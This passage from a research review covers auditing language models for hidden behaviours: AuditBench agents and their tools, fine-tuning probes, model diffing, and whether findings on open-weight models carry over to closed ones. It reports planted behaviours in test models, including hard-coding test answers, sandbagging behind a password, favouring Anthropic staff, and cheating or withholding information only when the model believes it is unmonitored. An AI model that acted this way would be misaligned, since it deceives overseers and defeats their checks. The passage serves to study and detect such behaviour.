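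In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format. The model can also be made to write what the user might say next. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer. When the agent used these techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The gain came from a second language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once. Agents with the same access can therefore differ greatly in what they find. An outsider may not have this access, because a service that accepts only chat messages doesn't allow text completion or prefilling.

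The tools that use internals had mixed results. On the document-trained models with weaker training against confession, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With stronger training, they scored below chat by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 on the conversation-trained ones. Automated text completion, a query-based tool, succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models, perhaps because raw text resembles their training data. But on the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with stronger training against confession, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

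Internal tools sometimes revealed behaviors that plain querying missed. In one version, the agent identified skepticism toward specific laws on AI in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of regulation. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the agent identified the behavior in 14 runs. But it did so in 15 runs with automated prefilling and in 15 with text completion, so queries could also reveal the behavior.

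In response to queries, the model that favored Anthropic researchers wrote user messages in which some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools revealed this clue. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies and identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

### From evidence to a correct guess

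Some tools that produced good evidence on their own barely helped the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, if a tool's output pointed to the behavior in 80% of runs, and the agent used the tool in half of those runs and understood the clue half the time, the tool would lead to the right answer in only 20% of runs.

In the experiments, agents that had text completion did not use it in two thirds of their runs. Other agents followed false leads. Steering a model toward honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents also failed to interpret good evidence. One planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked general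 questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating.

AuditBench therefore measures the combined effect of a tool, its setup, and Claude Haiku 4.5's skill at using it. The setup can matter a lot. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced both the honesty vector and the method of applying it, and reached success rates of about 83% to 91% on the document-trained models. On the same models, the original steering tool had reached 35% to 39%, and an agent without steering 42% to 44%. With these changes, a tool that changes activations performs as well as the best query-based tool on those models, but the paper did not test the conversation-trained models.

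Shenoy and colleagues gave the same agent their introspection adapter, the LoRA addition that makes a model describe its own fine-tuning. They report that the agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool based on internals. The revised AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for text completion, which removes most of that lead, although the two sets of runs may not be strictly comparable. Better engineering can more than double a tool's success rate, so a single ranking of tools by access would be premature. Better tools may also not be enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that activation oracles have given auditing agents no clear gains in practice.

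### Fine-tuning the model under audit

None of AuditBench's 13 tool sets included fine-tuning the target model. The benchmark compares querying with access to internals, so it is not evidence about how fine-tuning-only access compares with either.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, have since tested fine-tuning on seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. They reasoned that a model learns faster what it is already disposed to do. They trained each model on 200 examples of conduct related to its hidden behavior, and did the same with ordinary Qwen3-14B. When they updated only 10% to 20% of the parameters in a LoRA adapter, the models with planted behaviors learned the conduct much more readily than the ordinary model. Neither kind of model learned it when too few parameters were updated, and the difference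 shrank when too many were.

One study compared fine-tuning with prompting on five pairs of models built by its researchers. One model in each pair behaved badly only when the prompt implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompt attack exposed the bad behavior about equally often in both models of a pair. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters on examples of the bad behavior without that prompt distinguished the two models in all five pairs.

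Kane and colleagues' method is promising, but the auditor needs examples of the behavior she suspects, while the AuditBench agents had to work out what to look for. Kane and colleagues also selected AuditBench models that showed their behavior clearly, and they report no rates of false alarms or missed cases. A customer of a fine-tuning service can't choose what share of the parameters to train, so she might see no difference between two models that the method would distinguish. Kane and colleagues suggest that providers could add this option.

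In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to make models believe that they were not being monitored. They gave the models hidden goals, mostly through instructions to pursue them only when nobody was watching. A notice in the prompt that monitoring was off had limited effect, because the models often suspected a trick. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on invented documents that made the notice believable. In one test, a model acting as a sales assistant had to decide whether to tell a customer about its company's bad practices. With the notice, it withheld the information in 11% of runs before fine-tuning and in 90% afterwards.

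Such training could have made the models behave worse instead of revealing what they were already inclined to do, so the researchers also measured behavior when the prompt said that monitoring was on. On one set of programming tasks, cheating rose from 16% to 58% with monitoring off and stayed at zero with it on, which fits a change of belief. On another set, cheating with monitoring on also rose, from 3% to 32%, so training had changed more than the belief. A customer could run the same control with ordinary queries. If the behavior didn't appear, she couldn't conclude that the model had no hidden goal, because the documents might have failed to convince it.

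### Describing differences from outputs alone

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can look for what changed. Past comparisons, including the one by the agent that read average activation differences, used activations. Researchers can also compare two models' answers, which requires only queries.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between two models' outputs. The researchers collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped and summarized them. In the other, a separate "reader" model read the answers, and a sparse autoencoder applied to the reader's activations identified features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Both methods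 need only the compared models' outputs, so their similar overall performance is not evidence for or against the value of weight access.

The language-model and autoencoder methods produced different kinds of description. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method detected that the newer version used tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method detected more pipe and hyphen characters, which models use to draw tables. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% in the older version to 13.9% in the newer one.

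For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods reported harmful advice. The researchers checked such claims on 500 new prompts. The claim about harmful advice identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). A method that samples ordinary conversations can easily miss behavior this rare.

Both methods failed to detect that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user is a woman. They did correctly show that its answers were shorter and less detailed. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers to the 1,000 prompts, so no analysis of those answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they did not test this.

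One remedy is to let an agent choose the prompts. The language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind built an agent that prompts both models up to ten times, then tries to disprove its hypotheses about how they differ. It rarely reported a difference when the two models were the same. It also found real differences, such as Gemini 3 Flash's tendency to name the hero of a short story Elias Thorne.

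To test the agent on known differences, the team gave one copy of a model an odd behavior that appeared only under some condition. The agent was generally better at finding the behavior than the condition. In one case, it noticed that one model indented Python code differently, but not that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that could question only the altered model, without a second model for comparison, usually did worse.

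But this agent also missed the Gemma model's assumption about its user. The team attributes this more to the model than to the agent, because the fine-tuning had caused many other changes that were easier to notice. That explanation is reasonable, but an auditor of a commercial model would face the same problem, since a new version usually differs from the old one in many harmless ways.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) compares a method that uses weights with one that uses outputs. The weight method takes the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning and keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix, which isolates the planted behavior. The output method generates text by exaggerating the differences between two models' next-token scores. The two performed about equally well on AuditBench. The weight method greatly improved on earlier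 tools for models trained on documents, but barely helped with those trained on conversations. The output method doesn't need the weights, but it needs detailed scores for possible next tokens, which providers of closed models rarely supply.

### Finding a behavior and explaining it

The UK game and AuditBench reward auditors for finding a behavior, which is a different task from explaining it. An auditor can report that a model praises Anthropic researchers without learning how the model recognizes them or which components turn that recognition into praise.

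AuditBench counts the same description of a behavior as correct for all four versions of it, even though the versions were trained differently and may produce the behavior through different mechanisms. An agent could therefore get a perfect score without learning anything about mechanisms. The success of query-based tools is good evidence that queries can find behaviors, but almost no evidence that they can explain them. The modest results of the internal tools likewise don't show that those tools are poor at explaining behaviors.

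An auditor also has to find the condition that triggers a behavior. Kane and colleagues' method does not recover this trigger, and the Google DeepMind agent often missed it. But even a correct trigger would only describe when the behavior occurs. In the UK game, an auditor who discovered Cedar's password would have known how to switch off the underperformance, but not how the model produced it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) observes that research on deliberate underperformance has mostly studied behavior and the recovery of abilities rather than internal representations.

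In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to explaining a model's decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten attributes. Some models were also trained to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, proposed a rule, and used it to predict others.

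When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they didn't, gradient-based tools improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, but sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which translates a middle layer's activations into next-token predictions) gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients reflect which attributes affect the decision, while the other tools mostly show which attributes the model represents, whether or not it uses them. Probes have the same limitation.

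Such results can depend on how researchers build their test models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so its earlier poor results may be partly due to damage to the original models. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviors carries over to behaviors that arise naturally.

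Even a perfect score on Pando would not identify the mechanism behind a model's decisions. A model that buys only cheap red cars might check price and color separately, or it might have memorized which combinations to accept. The same rule predicts every decision in both cases, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models store the rule as written. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to intervene on the activations, which requires the weights even if she found the rule by asking the model.

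## Whether findings on open-weight models hold for closed ones

A researcher who wants to know why GPT-4.1 learned to praise bad poems can't intervene on its activations, so she may study an open-weight model in its place, as a proxy. She fine-tunes Qwen2.5-32B on the same tax dialogues and sees the same flattery. She then finds a direction in its activations that controls the flattery, and concludes that GPT-4.1 probably has a similar one. Outsiders have few other ways to draw conclusions about a closed model's mechanisms, so it matters how often these conclusions are right.

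### The premises of a proxy argument

The argument starts from an observation, the flattery in GPT-4.1, and needs three premises to reach its conclusion.

- Qwen shows the same effect as GPT-4.1, and not just a similar score. If Qwen has learned to be positive about everything while GPT-4.1 has learned to please the user, she is studying the wrong thing.
- The direction she found really produces the flattery in Qwen. Several circuits can reproduce one behavior, and a steering vector can work even if the model doesn't normally use it.
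- Two models that share the effect also share the mechanism. Even a single model can violate this, as Olmo did when bad medical advice and insecure code made it misaligned along almost unrelated directions.

Suppose she gives each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming that the ones before it are true. The probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, so even an argument with no obviously weak step has only about an even chance of holding up. If she gives the shared mechanism a probability of 0.5 instead, the combined probability falls to 0.32. More work on that premise would then help most, because raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 brings the combined probability back to 0.51, while raising the probability of a shared effect from 0.8 to 0.95 brings it only to 0.38.

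The probability that the argument holds is 0.51, but its conclusion could be true even if the argument fails. If she thinks GPT-4.1 has a 40% chance of having such a direction when a premise is false, the overall probability is 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.4, or about 0.71. She would need evidence other than the Qwen experiment to support that 40%.

The numbers also depend on what counts as the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond. They can perform the same function, sit at similar depths, appear at similar points in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or match in their geometry. It is therefore much safer to conclude that GPT-4.1 has some direction that controls flattery than to conclude that it has one halfway through its layers.

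### Whether models that agree do so for the same reasons

A team at Meta, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well open models can explain closed ones. They compared eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In their main test, the models read a passage and answered a yes-or-no question about it. For each question, the researchers computed the log-odds of the answer:

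*ℓ* = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no) = *z*·*v*

Here *z* is the model's final activation and *v* is a fixed direction for that model. The providers of these closed models reveal the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens, which is enough to calculate *ℓ*. An outsider can therefore learn how far *z* extends along *v* without seeing *z* itself.

They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in *ℓ*. A large change means the model's answer depended on that sentence. To compare two models, they used *r*², the share of the variation in one model's figures that a linear function of the other's can explain. Between open and closed models, the median *r*² was 0.67 for the log-odds but 0.40 for the effects of deleting sentences. When they deleted single words instead, the median *r*² for the effects of deletion was 0.17 across all pairs of models.

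The gap between 0.67 for answers and 0.40 for which sentences mattered overstates how much better the models agreed on answers. Two models that usually answer correctly will both have high log-odds when the answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no, which raises *r*² even if they agree on nothing else. When Chlenski and colleagues analyzed "yes" and "no" questions separately, the medians across all pairs were 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for which sentences mattered on "yes" questions, and 0.41 and 0.43 on "no" questions. Either way, the models agreed moderately on which sentences mattered, well above the 0.18 from shuffled data and well below the 0.91 or more from repeated measurements.

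Being closed made little difference, since the five open models whose internals the researchers could read agreed with one another no better than open models agreed with closed ones. Those five models had very similar patterns of attention, with a median *r*² of 0.90, but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in how deleting sentences affected another. Matching attention in two models would therefore be almost no evidence that their answers depended on the same sentences.

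The most useful result helps show when an open model can serve as a proxy for a closed one. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen2.5-14B's answer, Qwen correctly predicted which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question 63%. On the other prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not indicate when its predictions would be right. This tests an open model's predictions about a closed one, but only about which part of the input matters, and two models can rely on the same sentence but process it differently.

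### Mechanisms that recur

Some mechanisms appear in several models. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", which is complete as it stands. If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs another word at the end, such as "her". They patched activations between such pairs to find which components carry the information from "who" to the verb. In Pythia 1B, a few attention heads in the middle layers carried most of this information, and the same heads did so in seven different constructions. Larger Pythia models and two sizes of Gemma 3 also had a small set of heads for the task, though in models with more layers these heads were in earlier layers.

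The result did not extend to all grammar. Words like "any" and "ever" need a context such as a negation or a question, and the components that handled this varied between constructions. A researcher would therefore have no single mechanism to look for in a closed model.

Trott compared nine training runs, differing only in random seed, for each of four small Pythia models. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best such head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions varied much more, even between runs of the same size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had earlier followed several circuits through training. According to Trott, these also developed at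 similar times in models of different sizes.

These are favorable cases, because any model that predicts text benefits from keeping track of the previous word and of whether a verb still needs an object. A tendency to flatter probably depends more on how a company turns a base model into an assistant. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) studied another trait of this kind by giving nine models impossible puzzles and other questions and repeatedly rejecting their answers. After seven rejections, Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B expressed strong distress in over 70% of conversations, with lines such as "I give up". Google's closed Gemini models also expressed distress, but models from other companies did so less than 1% of the time.

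The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed distress about equally often, but later training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. Gemma is therefore a much better proxy for Gemini on this trait than a Qwen model of the same size would be. It is still imperfect, since Gemini apologized extravagantly but did not break down into incoherent text as Gemma did. Outsiders also can't check whether Gemini's distress has the same origin, because they can't compare Gemini with its base version.

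An open-weight model may not be a good match for a closed one even if the same developer made both. Schreiber and Goldstein included OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models in their tests of emergent misalignment and found none in them after training on insecure code, though GPT-4o clearly showed it.

Research on original training gives some support to the premise that the same data have the same effect on different models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and measured their loss on six tests. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated closely with those of models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computation to train. On some tests this was true even when the small models did no better than guessing. The correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD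 and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models. But all of these models were small, and loss is a narrower measure than behavior. The effects of fine-tuning can depend heavily on model size. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the amount of emergent misalignment correlated at 0.67 with the number of parameters.

### One crosscoder for two architectures

Studies of individual heads find only the functions that researchers thought to test. A crosscoder can compare two models more broadly because it learns one set of features for both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, from February 2026, was the first to do this for models with different architectures, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers reserved 5% of the features for one model and let both models use the rest.

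To test the shared features, they moved a steering vector from one model to the other. They first found a vector that made Llama sycophantic, using a method that doesn't involve the crosscoder. They picked the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to this vector, and averaged the Qwen directions of the same features:

*v*(Qwen) = Σ *cᵢbᵢ* / Σ *cᵢ*

where *bᵢ* is the Qwen direction of feature *i*, and *cᵢ* is the cosine similarity between its Llama direction and the original vector. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter users in much the same way as Llama.

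This is encouraging for the flattery researcher, since two companies' models have corresponding directions for flattery. As with other steering results, though, Qwen may not rely on that direction when it flatters someone without being steered. The method also needs activations from both models, so she can't extend the comparison to GPT-4.1.

A study of one model would have missed some of the features reserved for the other. One in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama led it to assert American superiority. When the researchers compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature in GPT-OSS that controlled whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text.

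The researchers chose the 5% figure, so it doesn't measure how different the models are. In tests on artificial data, reserving features helped the crosscoder find more of the concepts that only one model had, but it usually also mislabeled more shared concepts as exclusive. For the real models, the researchers therefore used a separately trained linear map to translate each direction into the other model, then checked whether steering had the same effect there. Many reserved features failed to transfer, as expected if they were exclusive, but some did.

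Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small models trained from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Of the features their crosscoder found, 18,940 (82%) were shared, 3,226 were only in the dense model, and 910 were only in the mixture of experts. These differences matter when an open-weight model is used as a proxy for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's architecture.

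That 82% is uncertain. The researchers classified features by the lengths of their vectors in the two models, and many that they counted as shared pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that a standard crosscoder overstates how much two very different models share. However, separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so the same concept could easily lie along unrelated directions in each. Transferring a steering vector, as in the experiment with Llama and Qwen, would be a better test of whether the features do the same thing.

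### Components that vary with family and scale

The same function is often found in different places in different models. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model represents the structure of computer code in its early layers and a Qwen model in its late ones.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) distinguishes between whether a method transfers to other models and whether a mechanism does. It predicted the side effects of steering with a feature from simple measurements, such as how crowded the directions around that feature are. Refitting the predictors for each model was useful in all four models tested, though least so in Gemma. But crowding was the best predictor only in GPT-2. This is little help with a closed model, since an outsider can't apply the method there and has no reason to expect the same measurement to predict best.

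Coarse matches can also make two models seem more similar than they are. In a case study of Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks it examined. Fourteen were MLP blocks, the large blocks that process each token separately. If a block takes part in every task, finding its counterpart in another model's circuit is weak evidence that the two models do any particular task in the same way.

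Wang, Fang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of a single function in *Mechanist* (August 2026). They built an AI system that designs and runs interpretability experiments, and had it study how models distinguish facts from other people's beliefs. For example, a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the model must say either where the final really is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is. In the open models, the system looked for attention heads that mattered for each kind of question. The table gives some of the models' scores, with the head that mattered most for reporting the belief.

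| Model | Correct on the fact | Correct on the belief | Main head for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 85% | 46% | None clearly identified |
| Pythia-1B | 79% | 83% | Layer 4, head 1 |
| OLMo-1B | 77% | 73% | Layer 2, head 11 |
| OLMo-7B | 99% | 76% | Layer 2, head 7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90% | 84% | Layer 0, head 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 97% | Layer 5, head 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 49% | Not testable |
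| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 55% | Not testable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 69% | Not testable |

The open models support a general claim about function, because in all three families the system found a head that was important for reporting someone's belief. Switching off this head in Pythia-1B cut the model's accuracy on beliefs from 86% to 34%, while its accuracy on facts stayed at 71%. The head's position varied, as one would expect from Trott's results. The mechanism for stating the fact despite someone's false belief also varied, in this case with model size. The system traced it to three heads in Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, and to a group of 25 in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B.

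Wang, Fang and colleagues had only answers from the closed models, and even comparing those with the open models' answers is unreliable. They gave the closed models multiple-choice questions about facts the models reliably knew, but scored the open models by which of two completions they assigned a higher probability. Even if the scores were comparable, a researcher couldn't use them to decide which open model to use as a proxy. GPT-5.4 matches Qwen2.5-3B on facts but is closest to Pythia-410M on beliefs. Qwen2.5-3B has a clearly identifiable attention head for reporting beliefs and Pythia-410M does not, so the two proxies lead to opposite predictions about whether GPT-5.4 has one.

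### A result that failed on GPT-4.1-nano

Sometimes open-weight models can't be used to explain an effect in a closed model because the effect doesn't occur there. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (May 2026), Xu, Zhong and colleagues reported fine-tuning models to rephrase text in a more human style. This worked in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, both base models and chat assistants. When they trained GPT-4.1-nano on the same data through OpenAI's service, it paraphrased the text accurately, but its style did not change as intended.

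Xu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may mix its own data or procedures into the training, but they could not check this. The chat format is an unlikely cause, because using it with two open chat models made only a modest difference. It is more plausible that the service trains only some of the weights. When Xu and colleagues trained only the last layer of Qwen3-8B, it kept much of the meaning without acquiring the style, as GPT-4.1-nano did. GPT-4.1-nano may also respond to this training differently from Llama and Qwen. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations from its training records, but a customer can't.

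### Making the argument stronger

One obvious improvement is to find the mechanism in several open families. If a researcher has no prior opinion and treats the closed model as another draw from the same pool, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that it has the mechanism after *k* successes in *n* families:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The probability of success in the next model family is 67% after one success in one family, 75% after two in two, and 86% after five in five. Xu and colleagues had two successes in two families before they tested GPT-4.1-nano, so the failure on that model was not especially surprising.

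The assumption that open and closed models belong to the same pool matters more than the formula. Fine-tuning on insecure code consistently caused emergent misalignment in 2 of 12 open models, so the formula gives the next model a 3/14, or 21%, chance of showing it. Yet GPT-4o shows the effect clearly. Two of the three open models with more than 200 billion parameters also showed it consistently, and counting only those three raises the probability to 60%. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but Schreiber and Goldstein use an outside estimate of 200 billion. Open models used as proxies should therefore resemble the closed model in whatever the effect depends on, which might be size, developer or age. When Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models for emergent misalignment, the two newest were the least susceptible, although age did not predict the ranking of the others.

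The flattery researcher should also train GPT-4.1 and her proxies on the same control data, and on several amounts of flattery. A match across the whole dose-response curve is less likely to be an accident than a match on a single score. Suppose flattering dialogues make up 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training data, and the rest are neutral. If Qwen starts to praise bad poems only between 25% and 50%, while GPT-4.1 praises them increasingly from 10% upward, she should doubt that the two models show the same effect.

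A researcher comparing open and closed models should pay more attention to the shapes of the curves than to where they rise, because the same training may affect one model more strongly than another. Domingues and colleagues suspect that one of their models hardly changed because LoRA has less effect on it. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) ran the same kinds of training on GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, repeating the first stage with five random seeds. But OpenAI's service set the training settings for GPT-4.1, while the researchers used rank-32 LoRA for the open models, so the study could not make the training equally strong for all three.

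Registering predictions before testing the closed model would help more, provided that rival explanations imply a different result. Suppose that removing the flattery direction from Qwen stops it from praising bad poems and bad business plans, but not from complimenting users on their looks. The researcher could then predict that training GPT-4.1 to be blunt about poems will make it blunt about business plans but not about looks. If this result is 70% likely when the models share a mechanism and 20% likely when they don't, a success would raise her confidence in a shared mechanism from 51% to 79%, and a failure would lower it to 28%.

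*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of whether models mimic the ideology in a prompt, comes close to this practice. The researchers registered a design that focused on open-weight models and analyzed seven of them. They then ran the full design on Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The comparison covers only behavior, but other researchers could use the same procedure to test a prediction derived from a mechanism.

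A remedy that works in both open and closed models is weaker evidence that they share a mechanism. Schreiber and Goldstein reduced emergent misalignment by stopping training early in open models and by lowering the learning rate in GPT-4o, but gentler training could limit many kinds of side effects, whatever causes them.

Developers of closed models can test for a mechanism directly, as OpenAI did when it looked for persona features in GPT-4o. Increasingly, both these developers and researchers who study open models have the tools for such tests. Anthropic has released software for tracing circuits and used it to study multi-step reasoning in the open models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations have worked together to replicate and extend this kind of analysis, according to Neuronpedia, an interpretability research website.

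A developer could run such a test for an outsider without releasing any weights. The flattery researcher would send OpenAI her prompts, her procedure for finding the direction, and her prediction of how much flattery will drop when OpenAI removes that direction from GPT-4.1. OpenAI would also remove random directions for comparison, and would report only the rates of flattery. It would need to agree in advance to publish the result whether or not her prediction held, because otherwise outsiders would hear mainly about the mechanisms that carried over from open-weight models.
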